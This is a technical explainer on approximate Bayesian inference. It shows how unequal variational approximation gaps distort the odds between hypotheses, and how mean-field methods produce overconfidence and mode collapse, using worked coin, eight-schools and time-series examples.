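# How approximate inference can bias which hypotheses a learning system believes

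## Hypotheses, posteriors and the need to approximate

In Bayesian inference, a learner gives each hypothesis a probability, then raises or lowers that probability according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data. The learner may be a statistician, a program that fits a climate model, or a neural network. The updating rule is one line of algebra, but applying it exactly usually requires a sum or an integral that no computer can finish, so most practical Bayesian learning relies on approximations. Every approximation has some error, which can be larger for some hypotheses than for others. When it is, the learner's beliefs tend to shift toward the hypotheses that are easier to approximate, for reasons unrelated to the data.

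### Bayes' rule for parameters and for hypotheses

Suppose somebody flips a coin ten times and gets seven heads, in some particular order. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair, so heads has probability one half. The other is that heads has a fixed but unknown probability θ, with every value between 0 and 1 equally plausible before the first flip.

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam’s Razor*, separates two levels of inference. At the first level the learner takes one hypothesis H as true and asks what its parameters are, given the data D. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

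p(θ | D, H) = p(D | θ, H) × p(θ | H) / p(D | H)

The prior, p(θ | H), is the distribution over θ before the learner sees the data. The likelihood, p(D | θ, H), is the probability of the data at a given value of θ. The posterior, on the left-hand side, is the distribution over θ after the learner has taken the data into account. For the coin, the likelihood is θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which peaks at θ = 0.7, and the posterior is a hump with most of its weight between about 0.4 and 0.9.

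The denominator, p(D | H), is the evidence, or marginal likelihood. It is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data, averaged over the parameters under the prior:

p(D | H) = ∫ p(D | θ, H) p(θ | H) dθ

At the first level the evidence is only a constant that makes the posterior add up to one, and people commonly ignore it. At the second level, where the learner compares whole hypotheses, everything the data contribute comes through it:

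p(fair | D) / p(unknown bias | D) = ( p(fair) / p(unknown bias) ) × ( p(D | fair) / p(D | unknown bias) )

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the ratio of the evidences. A fair coin gives any particular sequence of ten flips a probability of 1/1024. For the coin of unknown bias, the integral comes to 1/1320. A learner that began with even odds should now favour the fair coin by about 1.29 to 1, a probability of 56%.

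Seven heads in ten tosses favour the fair coin, even though a coin with θ = 0.7 gives the sequence a probability of about 0.0022, more than twice what the fair coin gives it. This is because the unknown-bias hypothesis allows θ to be anything, and its evidence averages over all the possible values, including those such as 0.1 and 0.2 that make seven heads very unlikely. With nine heads, the evidence for the unknown bias becomes 1/110, and the odds are about 9 to 1 against the fair coin.

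### Why the evidence penalises needless complexity

MacKay writes the evidence for a hypothesis with one well-determined parameter as the likelihood at the best-fitting value times an "Occam factor" smaller than one. The Occam factor is roughly the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior, which is the share of the parameter's original range that remains plausible given the data. For the coin it is about 0.34. If a hypothesis has many free parameters, each with a wide prior range, its evidence is multiplied by a similar factor for each one.

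The penalty can be enormous even with very few data. MacKay takes the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 and compares the rule "add a whole number each time" with a cubic formula that has three fractional coefficients. Both rules reproduce the four numbers. With plausible ranges for the unknown numbers in each rule, the evidence is about 1 in 10,000 for the first and about 2.5 in a trillion for the second. The odds therefore favor addition by forty million to one, even with no prior preference for simplicity. The cubic rule has much lower evidence because its probability is spread over the vast number of other sequences it could have produced.

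A hypothesis loses evidence by placing probability on outcomes that did not occur, not by having more parameters. Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, computed the evidence of four models for each of the 512 ways to label a three-by-three grid with two symbols. The model with no parameters, which gives every labelling a probability of 1/512, had the highest evidence on a large range of irregular labellings but not on the regular ones. In that sense it was a complex model, because it spread its probability so widely. In the coin example, which hypothesis spreads its probability more evenly depends on how the outcomes are described. The fair coin gives equal probability to all 1024 sequences, but it puts 66% on four, five or six heads, whereas the unknown bias puts 1/11 on each count from zero to ten. The ratio of the evidences is 1.29 under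 either description.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) argues that the evidence favours the most constrained model consistent with the data, and that this model does not always predict new data best. However, a learner still needs the evidence to compute the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule.

### Why exact calculation fails

The coin's integral has a textbook solution. Even if it didn't, a computer could approximate it by averaging the likelihood at a hundred evenly spaced values of θ. With a hundred values per parameter, a grid over two parameters has 10,000 points, and a grid over ten has 10²⁰. A large neural network has billions of parameters, far too many for this method.

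Discrete unknowns cause a different problem, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, give the example of n measurements that each came from one of K bell curves with unknown centres, with no record of which came from which. The integral is easy for any one assignment of measurements to curves, but the evidence is a sum over all Kⁿ assignments. With three curves and a hundred measurements, that is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ terms. Beal and Ghahramani (2003), in *The Variational Bayesian EM Algorithm for Incomplete Data*, add that the function under the integral in such models can have exponentially many well-separated peaks, because swapping the curves' labels doesn't change how well they fit the data. A method that thoroughly explores one peak may still miss most of the total.

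Settling for an approximate answer does not, in general, make inference tractable. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij) considers the task of finding the most probable explanation of some observations in a network of linked variables. This task is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the network grows. Finding an explanation whose probability is merely close to the maximum is also NP-hard. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) describes posterior probabilities as intractable in general, whether one computes them exactly or estimates them by sampling.

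Yet approximate methods often run fast and do well. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the algorithms succeed only on a restricted class of problems, such as networks whose connections are sparse in a particular way. The accuracy of an approximation therefore depends on the structure of the hypothesis it is applied to, and there is little reason to expect equal accuracy for two rival hypotheses with different structures.

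### KL divergence and the lower bound

To talk about the size of an approximation error one needs a measure of how far the approximate posterior, written q(θ), lies from the exact one. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = E[ log q(θ) − log p(θ | D, H) ]

The E is an average over values of θ drawn from q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so exchanging q and p generally gives a different number. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat in log evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by about 2.72.

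The KL divergence seems useless at first, since it contains the exact posterior, which is the thing nobody can compute. Two lines of algebra get round this. Bayes' rule allows p(D, θ | H) / p(D | H) to stand in for the exact posterior, and then the terms only need rearranging:

KL(q ‖ p) = E[log q(θ)] − E[log p(D, θ | H)] + log p(D | H)

log p(D | H) = ( E[log p(D, θ | H)] − E[log q(θ)] ) + KL(q ‖ p)

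The part in the large brackets is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It involves only q, the prior and the likelihood, so a computer can usually calculate or estimate it. Since the KL divergence is never negative, the bound is never larger than the log evidence. The approximation gap is the log evidence minus the bound, which by the identity equals the KL divergence from q to the exact posterior.

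In the coin example, the log evidence of the unknown-bias hypothesis is log(1/1320), or −7.19 nats. If q is the flat prior, as though the learner had learned nothing from the flips, the bound is exactly −10 and the gap is 2.81 nats. If q is the posterior that would be right after three heads and one tail, it is in the correct region but too wide, and the gap falls to 0.18. If q is the exact posterior, the gap is zero. The fair-coin hypothesis has no unknown parameter, so it has no gap under any method. A learner that compared bounds instead of evidences would therefore penalize the unknown-bias hypothesis by the full gap.

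### Four ways to approximate

In variational inference, the user picks a family of manageable distributions, and an optimiser searches it for the member, q, with the smallest KL divergence to the exact posterior. It does so by maximising the lower bound on the log evidence, which is equivalent because the log evidence does not depend on q. A common choice is the mean-field family, in which q treats the unknowns as independent. If the data determine only the sum of two quantities, then under the exact posterior one must be low when the other is high. No mean-field q can express that dependence, so even a perfect optimiser leaves a gap between q and the exact posterior. The method's advantage is speed. Blei and colleagues recommend it for jobs like fitting a model of text to a billion documents, where the user wants to try many models quickly and doesn't need a guarantee of accuracy.

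The Laplace approximation is much older. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) traces it to Pierre-Simon Laplace's work of 1774. The method finds the peak of the posterior, measures how sharply the logarithm curves there, and replaces the posterior with a bell curve that has the same peak and curvature. Multiplying the peak's height by its width gives an estimate of the evidence. For the coin, the bell curve has its centre at 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.145, and the estimated evidence is about 1/1238, while the true value is 1/1320. This overestimates the log evidence by 0.06 nats, but Laplace's formula is not a bound and can err in either direction. About 2% of the bell curve lies above θ = 1, outside the range of possible values. Beal and Ghahramani warn about bounded parameters like this one, and about posteriors with many peaks, because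 the method covers only one peak. The table of curvatures also grows with the square of the number of parameters.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from the posterior instead of deriving a formula for it. In the simplest version, the algorithm starts at some value of θ, proposes a nearby value, and compares prior times likelihood at the two points. It always moves if the new value scores higher. If the new value scores lower, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old. The evidence cancels out of this ratio, so the algorithm never needs it. If the chain runs for long enough, it visits each region of θ in proportion to its posterior probability. *Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) defines an approximate computation as one that would not give exact summaries of the posterior even with infinite computing time, and MCMC is not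 approximate by that standard. But real chains run for a finite time, and one that has to cross between distant peaks may never do so. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, says that MCMC may require a prohibitive amount of computation for large problems with millions of parameters. The samples also do not directly supply the evidence, which takes further methods to estimate.

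Amortized inference does most of its computation in advance. For the coin, a program would draw a value of θ from the prior, simulate ten flips with it, and repeat this many thousands of times. A neural network would then train on these pairs until it could turn any ten flips into a distribution over θ. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes the training objective as the KL divergence between the true and the approximate posterior, over data sets simulated from the model. *Amortized Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2024) explains that, after training, a new data set needs only one pass through the network, which typically takes a fraction of a second. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which excludes any method that needs more training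 or a further approximation algorithm when new data arrive. Because the same network handles every data set, it may be more accurate on some than on others.

### Wrong prior, wrong model, wrong calculation

A learner's posterior can be bad because of its prior, its model of the data, or its calculation. *Generalized Variational Inference* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2019) lists the corresponding assumptions behind an exact posterior: the prior expresses the best available judgement, some value of the parameters makes the likelihood match the real process, and computation is unlimited. A flat prior on θ is poor if the coin came from a national mint, where almost every coin is close to fair. The model is wrong if the flips are not independent, for example because the flipper has a habit that makes heads more likely after heads. The calculation is wrong if the learner uses Laplace's value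 of 1/1238 as the evidence.

More data help in only some of these cases. If the likelihood is right and the prior does not rule out the truth, the exact posterior concentrates around the true parameter and a bad prior matters less and less. Knoblauch and colleagues stress that the damage from a wrong likelihood persists however much data arrive. More data reduce only some calculation errors. The Laplace error for the coin shrinks as flips accumulate, because the posterior looks increasingly like a bell curve. But a mean-field q for two tightly linked parameters misses the link for as long as the exact posterior has one.

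In practice the three overlap. People choose priors partly because they make the computation easier, and for a neural network, whose individual weights have no clear meaning, the standard prior is a default bell curve that doesn't express anyone's beliefs. Knoblauch and colleagues also argue that if the prior and the likelihood are both wrong, there is no special reason to target the exact posterior, so departing from it is not always an error and a deliberately different objective may produce better beliefs. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes a growing research field built on this idea. The argument works well for departures that somebody designed for a purpose, but it is much weaker for an approximation whose accuracy happens to vary from one hypothesis to the next, because that changes the learner's beliefs by an amount nobody chose and, usually, nobody has measured.

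The error from approximation can be measured, at least in principle, because the exact posterior follows from the prior and the model alone. Calibration tests check the calculation using data simulated from the prior and the model, so they don't require knowing whether the coin is fair. Judging the prior or the model itself does require facts about the world.

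## How unequal approximation error changes the odds between hypotheses

A learner that compares several hypotheses needs an approximate posterior over each hypothesis's parameters and a weight for each hypothesis. Variational inference can set both by minimizing the KL divergence between the entire approximation and the exact joint posterior over hypotheses and parameters. The resulting weights differ from the exact posterior probabilities whenever the approximation gap differs between hypotheses.

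### The weight formula

Let p_k be the exact posterior probability of hypothesis k, q_k(θ) the approximate posterior for its parameters, and g_k its approximation gap in nats. The weights w_k that minimise the overall KL divergence are

w_k = p_k exp(−g_k) / Z, with Z = Σ p_j exp(−g_j)

where Z only makes the weights add up to one. Volant, Martin Magniette and Robin (2011), in *Variational Bayes approach for model aggregation in unsupervised classification with Markovian dependency*, proved this while building a method to separate normal from abnormal observations, which they applied to public-health surveillance.

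The proof is short. The approximation gives hypothesis k with parameters θ a density of w_k q_k(θ), and the exact posterior gives it p_k p(θ | D, k). The logarithm of the ratio is log(w_k / p_k) plus log(q_k(θ) / p(θ | D, k)). The average of the second term over θ drawn from q_k is the KL divergence from q_k to the exact posterior within hypothesis k, which is the gap. Therefore

overall KL = Σ w_k [ log(w_k / p_k) + g_k ]

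Now write r_k for p_k exp(−g_k) / Z and move the gap inside the logarithm:

overall KL = Σ w_k log(w_k / r_k) − log Z

The sum is itself a KL divergence, between the weights w and the weights r, so it is smallest when they are equal. The term log Z does not depend on w. The minimum is therefore at w_k = r_k, which is the formula. For any two hypotheses it gives

log(w_1 / w_2) = log(p_1 / p_2) − (g_1 − g_2)

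so the log odds shift by exactly the difference between the gaps.

A learner can apply the formula without knowing any p_k or g_k. The exact probability p_k is proportional to the prior times the evidence, and the log evidence minus the gap g_k is the lower bound (ELBO). So w_k is proportional to the prior times exp(ELBO), which is what Bayes' rule gives if exp(ELBO) replaces the evidence. Kejzlar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) do the minimisation explicitly in *Black Box Variational Bayesian Model Averaging*, fitting one distribution over models and their parameters together, but the simple substitution gives the same weights.

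### An example with two hypotheses

Suppose hypotheses A and B have equal priors and log evidences of −100 and −101. The exact odds are e to 1 in favour of A, so A has a probability of 0.73. A has strongly linked parameters, and its lower bound is 4 nats below its log evidence. B is easier to approximate, and its lower bound is only 1 nat below. The lower bounds are then −104 and −102. A learner that uses them gives B odds of e² to 1, a probability of 0.88, even though the data favour A.

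Other gaps give other answers with the same data and priors:

| Gap of A (nats) | Gap of B (nats) | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.98 |

If the gap is the same for both hypotheses, it cancels when the weights are normalised, whatever its size. With a gap of 400 nats in each, the approximate posteriors within both hypotheses would be terrible, but the odds between the hypotheses would be exactly right. In the last row, the ranking is correct but the confidence is far too high, so unequal approximation error can make a learner overconfident even when it picks the right hypothesis.

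The table also shows how a better approximation can produce worse beliefs. If the gaps for A and B are both 4 and only B's is reduced, to 1, the probability of A falls from the correct 0.73 to 0.12. Turner, Berkes and Sahani, in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models*, make the same point about fitting parameters. They argue that learning depends more on the bound being equally tight everywhere than on how tight it is. In their example, the loosest of three approximations could give the least biased estimate.

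In *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, Xu (2026) calculates how much unequal gaps can distort the probabilities of hypotheses. The ranking of two hypotheses flips exactly when the better one leads by less than the difference between their gaps. For any number of hypotheses, the error in the probability of any hypothesis, or any group of them, is at most tanh(Δ/4), where Δ is the largest gap minus the smallest. For the 3-nat difference in the example, the limit is 0.64 and the actual error is 0.61. For a difference of half a nat, the limit is 0.12.

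More data often help, even if the gaps stay unequal. *Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation* (2023) shows that, for a class of models, the difference between two bounds equals the log ratio of the evidences plus an error that stays bounded as data accumulate. If one hypothesis predicts better than the other, its lead in log evidence keeps growing and eventually far exceeds this error. The error matters most when there are few data or the hypotheses predict almost equally well.

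### When the premises fail

The formula applies to a learner that ranks hypotheses by their lower bounds, and the relevant gap is that of the bound used for ranking. This gap can differ from the error in the posteriors the learner reports. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes many candidate statistical models for a problem and the system averages their answers. It samples from each model's posterior with MCMC, which may be nearly exact, but it weights the models by a lower bound on their evidence. Each model's answers can then be excellent while the log odds between models are off by several nats. A learner with poor approximate posteriors would still get the odds right if it estimated each hypothesis's evidence separately and accurately.

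The proof does not assume that q_k is the best member of its family, so if an optimiser stops early or gets stuck, the shortfall adds to the gap. In the coin example, the exact probability of a fair coin is 56%. A learner that leaves q at the flat prior for the unknown-bias hypothesis gets 96%, and one that improves q to the posterior for three heads and one tail gets 61%. A hypothesis can therefore lose weight because its optimiser had a bad starting point or too little computing time.

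Some estimates of the evidence are too high, which reverses the effect and favours the hypothesis with the largest error. If the estimated log evidence exceeds the true one by h_k, the weights are proportional to p_k exp(h_k). Overestimates of 4 nats for A and 1 nat for B would give A a probability of 0.98. Kejzlar and colleagues note that the harmonic mean estimator, a popular way to compute the evidence from posterior samples, is unstable and tends to overestimate. Overestimates are especially dangerous when an optimiser searches over many model settings, because it can move toward settings where the estimate is most inflated. For this reason Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, calls it essential that the ELBO is a lower bound.

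If A's lower bound exceeds B's upper bound, A must have more evidence than B. In the example above, A's lower bound of −104 is too low to establish its lead, because any upper bound for B must be at least −101, B's true log evidence. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) obtains lower bounds from a sampling algorithm and upper bounds by running it in reverse from an exact posterior sample. Such samples are normally unavailable, but when data are simulated from the model, the parameters that generated them are an exact posterior sample. *Bounding Evidence and Estimating Log-Likelihood in VAE* (Struski, Mazur and colleagues, 2022) instead derives an upper bound on the gap between the log evidence and its lower bound.

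### One model written in two ways

The gap can differ between two programs that express the same hypothesis, so it is not a measure of how complicated the hypothesis is. Xu shows this using the estimated effects of coaching in eight schools, a standard teaching example. The model assumes that each school's true effect comes from a bell curve with an unknown centre μ and an unknown width τ. One program, the centred form, draws the eight effects directly from that curve. Another, the non-centred form, draws eight numbers from a standard bell curve, multiplies each by τ and adds μ. The two programs define the same model, and a numerical check at 200,000 points found no difference beyond rounding error. They therefore have the same evidence, with a logarithm of −31.31.

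Their lower bounds differ. With a mean-field q, the centred program scored −33.41 and the non-centred one −31.61, so the same hypothesis received about six times as much weight in the non-centred form. In the centred form, the eight effects must be close together when τ is small but can spread out when it is large. This gives the posterior a funnel shape, which a mean-field bell curve fits badly. The non-centred form's choice of variables removes most of this dependence on τ.

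A better q reduced the problem but did not remove it. Under the procedure Domke uses, which fits a bell curve with correlations and then refines the bound by sampling, the two forms still differed by a factor of 1.9, and by a factor of 8.9 in a version with 64 groups. In a wider set of mean-field tests, the factor reached 32. For some models the centred program scored higher instead, so always preferring one form would not fix the error.

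Xu then compared the eight-schools model with nine simpler competitors whose evidence has an exact formula. Eight had lower evidence than the eight-schools model but ranked above it when it was written in centred form, even after heavy refinement of the bound. When six language models wrote programs for three problems of this kind, one always used the centred form and another never did. If language models wrote a system's hypotheses, the weight of each hypothesis would therefore depend partly on which language model wrote it.

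So the gap depends on the combination of hypothesis, data, choice of variables and approximation method. A hypothesis is easy to approximate only relative to a particular method and a particular way of writing the hypothesis.

### Other reasons for favouring a hypothesis

A learner may be designed to favour simple hypotheses by giving them higher priors. Unequal approximation error can have a similar effect, because a hypothesis with few unknowns often has a small gap. But a hypothesis with more unknowns can have the smaller gap. Under a mean-field q, a hypothesis with a hundred parameters that are independent in the posterior has a gap of zero, if the family contains each parameter's exact posterior distribution. A hypothesis with only two parameters, whose posterior is Gaussian with a correlation of 0.999, has a gap of −½ log(1 − 0.999²), or 3.1 nats. This difference would multiply the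 odds against the two-parameter hypothesis by about 22.

One can always treat the factor exp(−g_k) as part of the prior, but this altered prior would depend on the data, the optimiser and the choice of variables. Two people who coded the same model differently could then give it different priors, which a preference for simple hypotheses would not justify. The evidence also already contains an Occam factor, and the gap adds a further penalty.

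A wrong model of the data can also produce bad weights, even when the calculation is exact. Kejzlar and colleagues describe a choice between a mediocre model and one that is perfect almost everywhere but far off at a single point. Exact Bayesian weighting will typically select the mediocre one. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) notes that weighting by evidence assumes at least one candidate model is adequate. If none is, the posterior probabilities are hard to interpret even when they are exact. Repeating the comparison on a problem small enough for exact calculation can distinguish this fault from unequal gaps, because exact calculation removes the effect of the gaps but not that of a wrong model.

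Chance error comes from estimating the evidence with a limited number of random draws. In importance sampling, a program draws parameters from q, computes the prior times the likelihood divided by q for each draw, and averages the results. This gives an unbiased estimate of the evidence, however crude q is, as long as q covers every region the posterior does. Unlike the gap in a fixed lower bound, the error in this estimate varies from run to run, and more draws bring the estimate closer to the true value.

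When estimates are very noisy, even ones that are right on average can act much like a bound. Most runs give estimates that are somewhat too low, and a few give estimates that are enormously too high. If the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 nats, a typical run is 2 nats too low, but with a standard deviation of 0.5 it is only about 0.1 too low. Estimates are noisier for a hypothesis that q fits poorly, so in most runs that hypothesis loses weight much as it would under a bound. Adding more draws can be slow to help. In the eight-schools comparison, going from one draw to 2000 reduced the difference between the two forms from 1.8 nats to 0.8.

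In some problems, a modest bias is worth accepting for more stable weights. Volant and colleagues simulated sequences of 100 observations and weighted models with up to seven components. The weights from the lower bound varied less than those from importance sampling, but matching the two sets would have required moving 0.07 to 0.18 of the total probability between models.

### Whether a bias toward tractable hypotheses could be useful

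There is a case for keeping the discounted weights, since they minimise a sensible measure of overall error. In the example with A and B, the overall KL divergence is 3.19 nats if the learner uses the exact weights with its imperfect posteriors, and 2.19 if it uses the discounted ones. Domke explains the formula as reducing the weight of models whose posteriors are poorly approximated. This makes sense for a learner that has to predict something. Hypothesis A may be more probable, but the learner has only the predictions of a distorted version of A. It may do better by relying on B, whose predictions it can compute accurately. A hypothesis that takes little computation is also more useful to someone who has to act within a second.

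This defence depends on the learner using the bad approximations. Suppose it keeps the discounted weights but replaces the posteriors inside A and B with exact ones, which is close to what Domke's system does. The discount then has no benefit, and it raises the overall divergence from zero, its value under the exact weights, to 0.83 nats. Even a learner that keeps its bad approximations may gain nothing from the discount, because a gap can come from parameters that don't affect the prediction being made, and the overall divergence counts those errors too.

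The argument is weaker still if the weights are used to answer a question about the world, such as whether a drug works or which of two mechanisms caused an accident. The best weights are then the exact posterior probabilities, and A's probability is 0.73 however awkward its parameters are. Someone who reads 0.12 as the learner's degree of belief will be misled and cannot recover the 0.73 without knowing the gaps.

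The size of the discount is also arbitrary. Each nat of gap reduces a hypothesis's weight by the same factor whatever the stakes, so a disaster gets the same discount as a trivial possibility that is equally hard to model. The discount is also a poor guide to practical difficulty, since rewriting a few lines of a program can remove most of it, as in the eight-schools case.

A learner that separates inference from decisions can get most of the benefit without distorting its beliefs. Lopez, Boyeau and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making with Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, argue that the approximation that works best for learning a model may not be the best one for making decisions with it. They recommend choosing the model first, then fitting several new approximate posteriors for the decision. Similarly, a learner short of time could estimate the probabilities of A and B as accurately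 as it can, then decide whether A's better support justifies the extra computation. That choice can take the stakes into account, and anyone who disagrees with it can still see that the data favoured A.

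## Overconfidence and the loss of rival explanations

The weight formula assumes that the learner keeps a separate approximate posterior for each hypothesis. Many learners instead fit one q to all their unknowns. A mean-field q usually understates the uncertainty about each unknown, and when several explanations fit the data, it can keep only one. Both effects come from the direction of the KL divergence that variational inference minimises.

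### Why q tends to be too narrow

KL(q ‖ p) is an average over values drawn from q, so a region that q leaves out adds nothing to it. If q copies the shape of the exact posterior inside a region that holds a share m of the posterior's probability, and puts no probability outside that region, the divergence is −log m. This is 0.11 nats when q leaves out a tenth of the posterior and 0.69 nats when it leaves out half. But if q gives any probability to values that the exact posterior rules out, the divergence is infinite. When q cannot take the right shape, the divergence is therefore usually lower if q covers too little of the posterior than if it extends beyond it.

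A Gaussian posterior over two unknowns shows how large the effect can be. Suppose its contours are ellipses tilted at 45 degrees, with variance a along the long axis and b along the short one. Each unknown then has variance (a + b)/2, and the covariance between them is (a − b)/2. The mean-field q is a Gaussian with the same centre, in which the two unknowns are independent and have variances d₁ and d₂. Its divergence from the exact posterior is

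KL(q ‖ p) = ½ (Λ₁₁d₁ + Λ₂₂d₂ − log d₁ − log d₂) + constant

where Λ is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. The derivative with respect to d₁ is zero when 1/d₁ = Λ₁₁, so the best q matches the diagonal of the precision matrix and generally gets the variances wrong. The determinant of the covariance matrix is ab, which makes Λ₁₁ equal to (a + b)/(2ab). Therefore

d₁ = d₂ = 2ab/(a + b)

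The true variance is the ordinary average of a and b, while the mean-field variance is their harmonic mean, which is smaller unless a and b are equal. The mean-field variance never exceeds 2b, however large a becomes, so the short axis largely determines the width of q.

With a = 1.9 and b = 0.1, each unknown has a variance of 1 and the correlation is 0.9. The mean-field variance is 0.19, so an interval that contains 95% of q contains only 61% of the exact posterior. The approximation gap is 0.83 nats. In this two-dimensional case, when the gap is g, the mean-field variance is exp(−2g) times the exact variance.

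The quantity 1/Λ₁₁ is the variance that the first unknown would have if the value of the other were known (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024, *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*). With more unknowns, a mean-field Gaussian gives each one the variance it would have if all the others were known.

### Confidence that grows with the error

This becomes serious when unknowns form a long chain. Turner and colleagues study a quantity that drifts over time. Each value is the previous one multiplied by L, the persistence, plus random noise. If the noise has variance 1 − L², every value has variance 1 before any measurement.

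A mean-field q has one factor for each time step, and the fitting procedure updates them one at a time. Each update combines that step's measurement with a bell curve based on the two neighbouring values. The previous value contributes a precision of 1/(1 − L²) and the next one L²/(1 − L²), so the bell curve's variance is (1 − L²)/(1 + L²). The calculation uses the neighbours' means but not their variances, so uncertainty about the previous value has no effect on uncertainty about the current one.

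For a long stretch without measurements, the results are:

| Persistence L | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Gap per time step (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.34 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.35 |

As the links between time steps get stronger, the independence assumption becomes less accurate and q becomes narrower. In the last row, a learner would report a standard deviation of about 0.03 for a quantity whose standard deviation is 1. Turner and colleagues remark that a good approximation would instead report more uncertainty where it is likely to be inaccurate. Precise measurements at every step reduce the problem, because each measurement then largely determines the estimate at its own step, regardless of the neighbouring steps.

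The last column of the table equals ½ log(1 + L²), which can never exceed 0.35 nats. Between the first row and the last, the gap per step hardly changes, while the variance goes from about ten times too small to a thousand times too small. A small gap per unknown therefore does not guarantee sensible error bars. Margossian and Saul (2023) explain why in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, using entropy to measure overall spread. A mean-field q loses entropy because it shrinks each variance, but it gains some back because it ignores the links between unknowns. In one of their examples, every variance is too small by a constant factor, yet the shortfall in entropy per unknown can be arbitrarily small.

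### How q drops all but one explanation

Now suppose the exact posterior consists of several separate regions, each a different explanation of the data, and explanation j holds a share π_j of the probability. If q has a single peak that must fit inside one region, its divergence splits into two parts:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_j) − log π_j

Here p_j is the exact posterior within explanation j. The first term, the misfit, measures how badly q matches that explanation taken alone. The best q sits on the peak where log π_j minus the misfit is largest. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, derives the same formula and notes that it has no direct penalty for the explanations q leaves out.

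Suppose one explanation has a probability of 90% and its rival has 10%. The more probable explanation has two parameters with a correlation of 0.997, so a mean-field q has a misfit of 2.5 nats. The rival's parameters are independent, so q can match it exactly. The total misfit is 2.5 + 0.11 = 2.61 nats if q is placed on the 90% explanation and 2.30 nats if it is placed on the 10% explanation. The optimiser should therefore place q on the 10% explanation, which q will then give a probability of one. A learner with a separate q for each explanation, weighted by the formula for unequal gaps, would have given the 10% explanation a probability of 58%, which is also far too high, but would have left 42% for the better explanation.

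*Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz, 2025) derives the threshold at which the approximation q switches from one explanation to another. When two explanations are fully separate and their misfits differ by δ nats, q settles on the one that is harder to fit only if its probability is above 1/(1 + exp(−δ)). With δ = 2.5, the threshold is 92.4%. At 92%, q gives that explanation no weight, and at 93% it gives it all the weight, so one more observation could turn certainty in one explanation into certainty in the other.

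Sheng and colleagues also show that q can lose an explanation even when it is not restricted to a single peak. The factors of their mean-field q can have any shape, including two peaks. Suppose that two unknowns are both low under one explanation and both high under the other. If q gave some probability to each explanation, it would also have to give some to the combinations low–high and high–low, because it treats the unknowns as independent. The exact posterior gives those combinations zero probability, so the divergence would be infinite. When the explanations overlap slightly, the divergence is finite, but Sheng and colleagues prove that q still concentrates on one of them if the overlap is small enough.

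A change of variables can let the learner keep both explanations. If the learner describes the two unknowns by their sum and difference, the explanations differ only in the sum, and a mean-field q can give the sum two peaks. Sheng and colleagues build a method that searches for such a rotation while fitting q. They designed it for two explanations and leave the general case to future work.

Even a q that could represent every explanation may lose some during fitting. In *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*, Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026) fitted q to a two-peaked posterior over 512 unknowns, with 80% of the probability in one peak and 20% in the other. Their q also had two peaks, with adjustable positions and widths. Both of q's peaks moved onto the same peak of the posterior. Starting them wide enough to cover the whole posterior did not prevent this, nor did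 keeping them that wide.

Annealing did prevent this loss. The learner first fits q to a flattened version of the posterior, in which the peaks are connected, and then gradually restores the original shape. This worked when the initial flattening was strong enough and the restoration slow enough. Fogliani and colleagues found the same with a neural network as q. However, their main experiments fixed the weights of q's two peaks at one half each, so even a q that covered both explanations would have given them 50% each where the right answer was 80% and 20%.

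Losing a peak does harm only when the peaks make different predictions. When a learner fits a mixture of bell curves, for example, two peaks may differ only in how the groups are labeled. Their predictions are then identical, so keeping only one of them loses no information about the world.

### When q is too wide

A mean-field q can be underconfident as well as overconfident, although variational inference has a reputation for overconfidence. In the example with a = 1.9 and b = 0.1, q has a variance of 0.19 in every direction, which is 0.1 times the exact variance along the long axis and 1.9 times the exact variance along the short axis. These two ratios average exactly one. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that the ratio always averages one over the principal axes of a Gaussian posterior, for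 any number of unknowns. A q that underestimates the variance along some of these axes must therefore overestimate it along others.

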